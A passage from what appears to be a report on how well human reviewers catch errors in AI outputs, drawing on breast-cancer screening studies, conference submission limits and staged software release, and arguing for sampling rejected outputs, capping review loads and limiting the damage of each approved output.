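Many evaluations don't follow up rejections. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study that added images with the AI's highest risk score to a consensus meeting. The study counted a case as negative if no cancer turned up or if nobody recommended further examination, so it would count a panel as right even if the panel had dismissed a real cancer.

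Following up a random sample of dismissed outputs takes less work than following up all of them. If none of 100 sampled outputs was correct, the share of correct outputs among all those dismissed is probably below 3%. That limit may still be too high. Among the 1,800 women dismissed after an AI-only flag in Stockholm, 3% would mean 54 missed cancers. If a sample of 300 also contained no correct outputs, the limit would fall to about 1%, or 18 cancers. A software project could test a sample of rejected changes, and a laboratory could try a few of the research ideas it turned down.

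### Limit how much each person reviews

People miss more targets when targets are rare, and reviewers approve more AI-written code as they gain experience with it, though this may be partly because the code is better. These findings are reasons to limit how much one person reviews, but they don't show what the limit should be. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign reviewers different amounts of AI output and compare the errors they miss.

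STOC's organisers limited each author to five papers so that the committee could discuss submissions properly. They had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC 2027's *Submissions* lists 1,665. Three reviews per paper would mean about 50 for each of the committee's 99 members, though outside reviewers share the work.

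Limiting the number of outputs per reviewer controls the total even when the number of authors grows, unlike a limit per author, but it creates a queue. Outputs in the queue should wait or go to an automatic check, and if an organisation uses some without review, it should record them as unreviewed. The delay can be serious when patients are waiting for a result.

### When detection is near chance, limit the action

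If reviewers reject wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, review doesn't make the accepted outputs more reliable. The coin-tossing reviewer at the start of this report, for example, leaves the error rate at 10%. A safety assessment should then use the AI's own error rate, however many people have signed off on the output.

An organisation can instead limit the damage from each mistake. Suppose 5 of 100 AI-written software changes are faulty, and each faulty change does 100 units of harm if every user receives it. Releasing all 100 to every user does 500 units of harm. A reviewer who rejects half the changes at random cuts this to 250 on average, but also discards about half of the 95 good changes. If the organisation first releases each change to 1% of users and detects four of the five faults at that stage, the total harm is 104 units, and it can keep all the good changes.

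The same approach works for a research idea that a laboratory can try in a small pilot. In medicine, it would mean giving AI more authority only as results accumulate. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA* that the American Medical Association's new framework for AI agents also requires evidence before they gain clinical authority.

Limited release needs monitoring that can detect the harm, and a way to reverse it. It doesn't help if one mistake publishes private medical records, or if the damage appears only years later. When an error would be serious and nobody can check the output or reverse the action, the safest choice is not to act on the output, even though that means losing whatever the AI would have contributed.

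### Reasons to keep human review

The strongest practical reason to keep human review is that it removes many false findings. In London, arbitration spared many healthy women a recall and kept almost all the screen-detected cancers, although it performed near chance on the cancers screening had missed. A programme can't separate those groups in advance, because nobody knows which women will develop an interval cancer. It can only separate the marks that no radiologist supports and measure how well reviewers judge them. If reviewers do no better than chance on those marks, the programme could reduce false alarms by raising the AI's threshold instead, which at least uses the AI's own ranking of the cases.

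Review also spreads knowledge. A programmer who reads a colleague's change learns how that part of the program works, even if the change contains no errors. STOC's organisers likewise want authors who can discuss their results with other researchers. These benefits justify some review even where people find few errors, but people can get them by reading a selection of outputs, without delaying every output for approval.

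Someone must also be accountable for what happens. Medical boards can discipline a doctor but have no power over the software, so removing the doctor from a decision could leave nobody accountable to the board. But blaming a reviewer for an error they had no realistic way to detect won't prevent the next one. Organisations can also make a named person responsible for choosing the tool, setting its threshold and following up its results. That person can change how the system works, which a reviewer who can only accept or reject its output usually can't.

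Bypassing review may erode the skills needed to judge AI output. FSMB lists skill degradation among the possible harms of relying too much on AI, but doesn't estimate its size. In a design like Verboom's, radiologists would see fewer ordinary mammograms and a larger share of confusing ones, which might weaken their sense of what is normal. Hospitals could have them read a random sample of all cases without AI, both as training and to measure their accuracy.

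Measuring how well reviewers catch errors takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, an organisation would have to check roughly 50,000 outputs to find 50 natural errors. Planting 50 errors takes much less work, and several hospitals or companies could share the cost of a common test set. Checking cases where the reviewer and the AI disagree finds more errors for the same effort than checking random cases, but it misses the errors they share. If errors are both rare and minor, it may not be worth measuring the reviewers, or even employing them for this purpose. If one error could be catastrophic, the organisation needs limits on what a single approved output can do, even if reviewers catch most errors.
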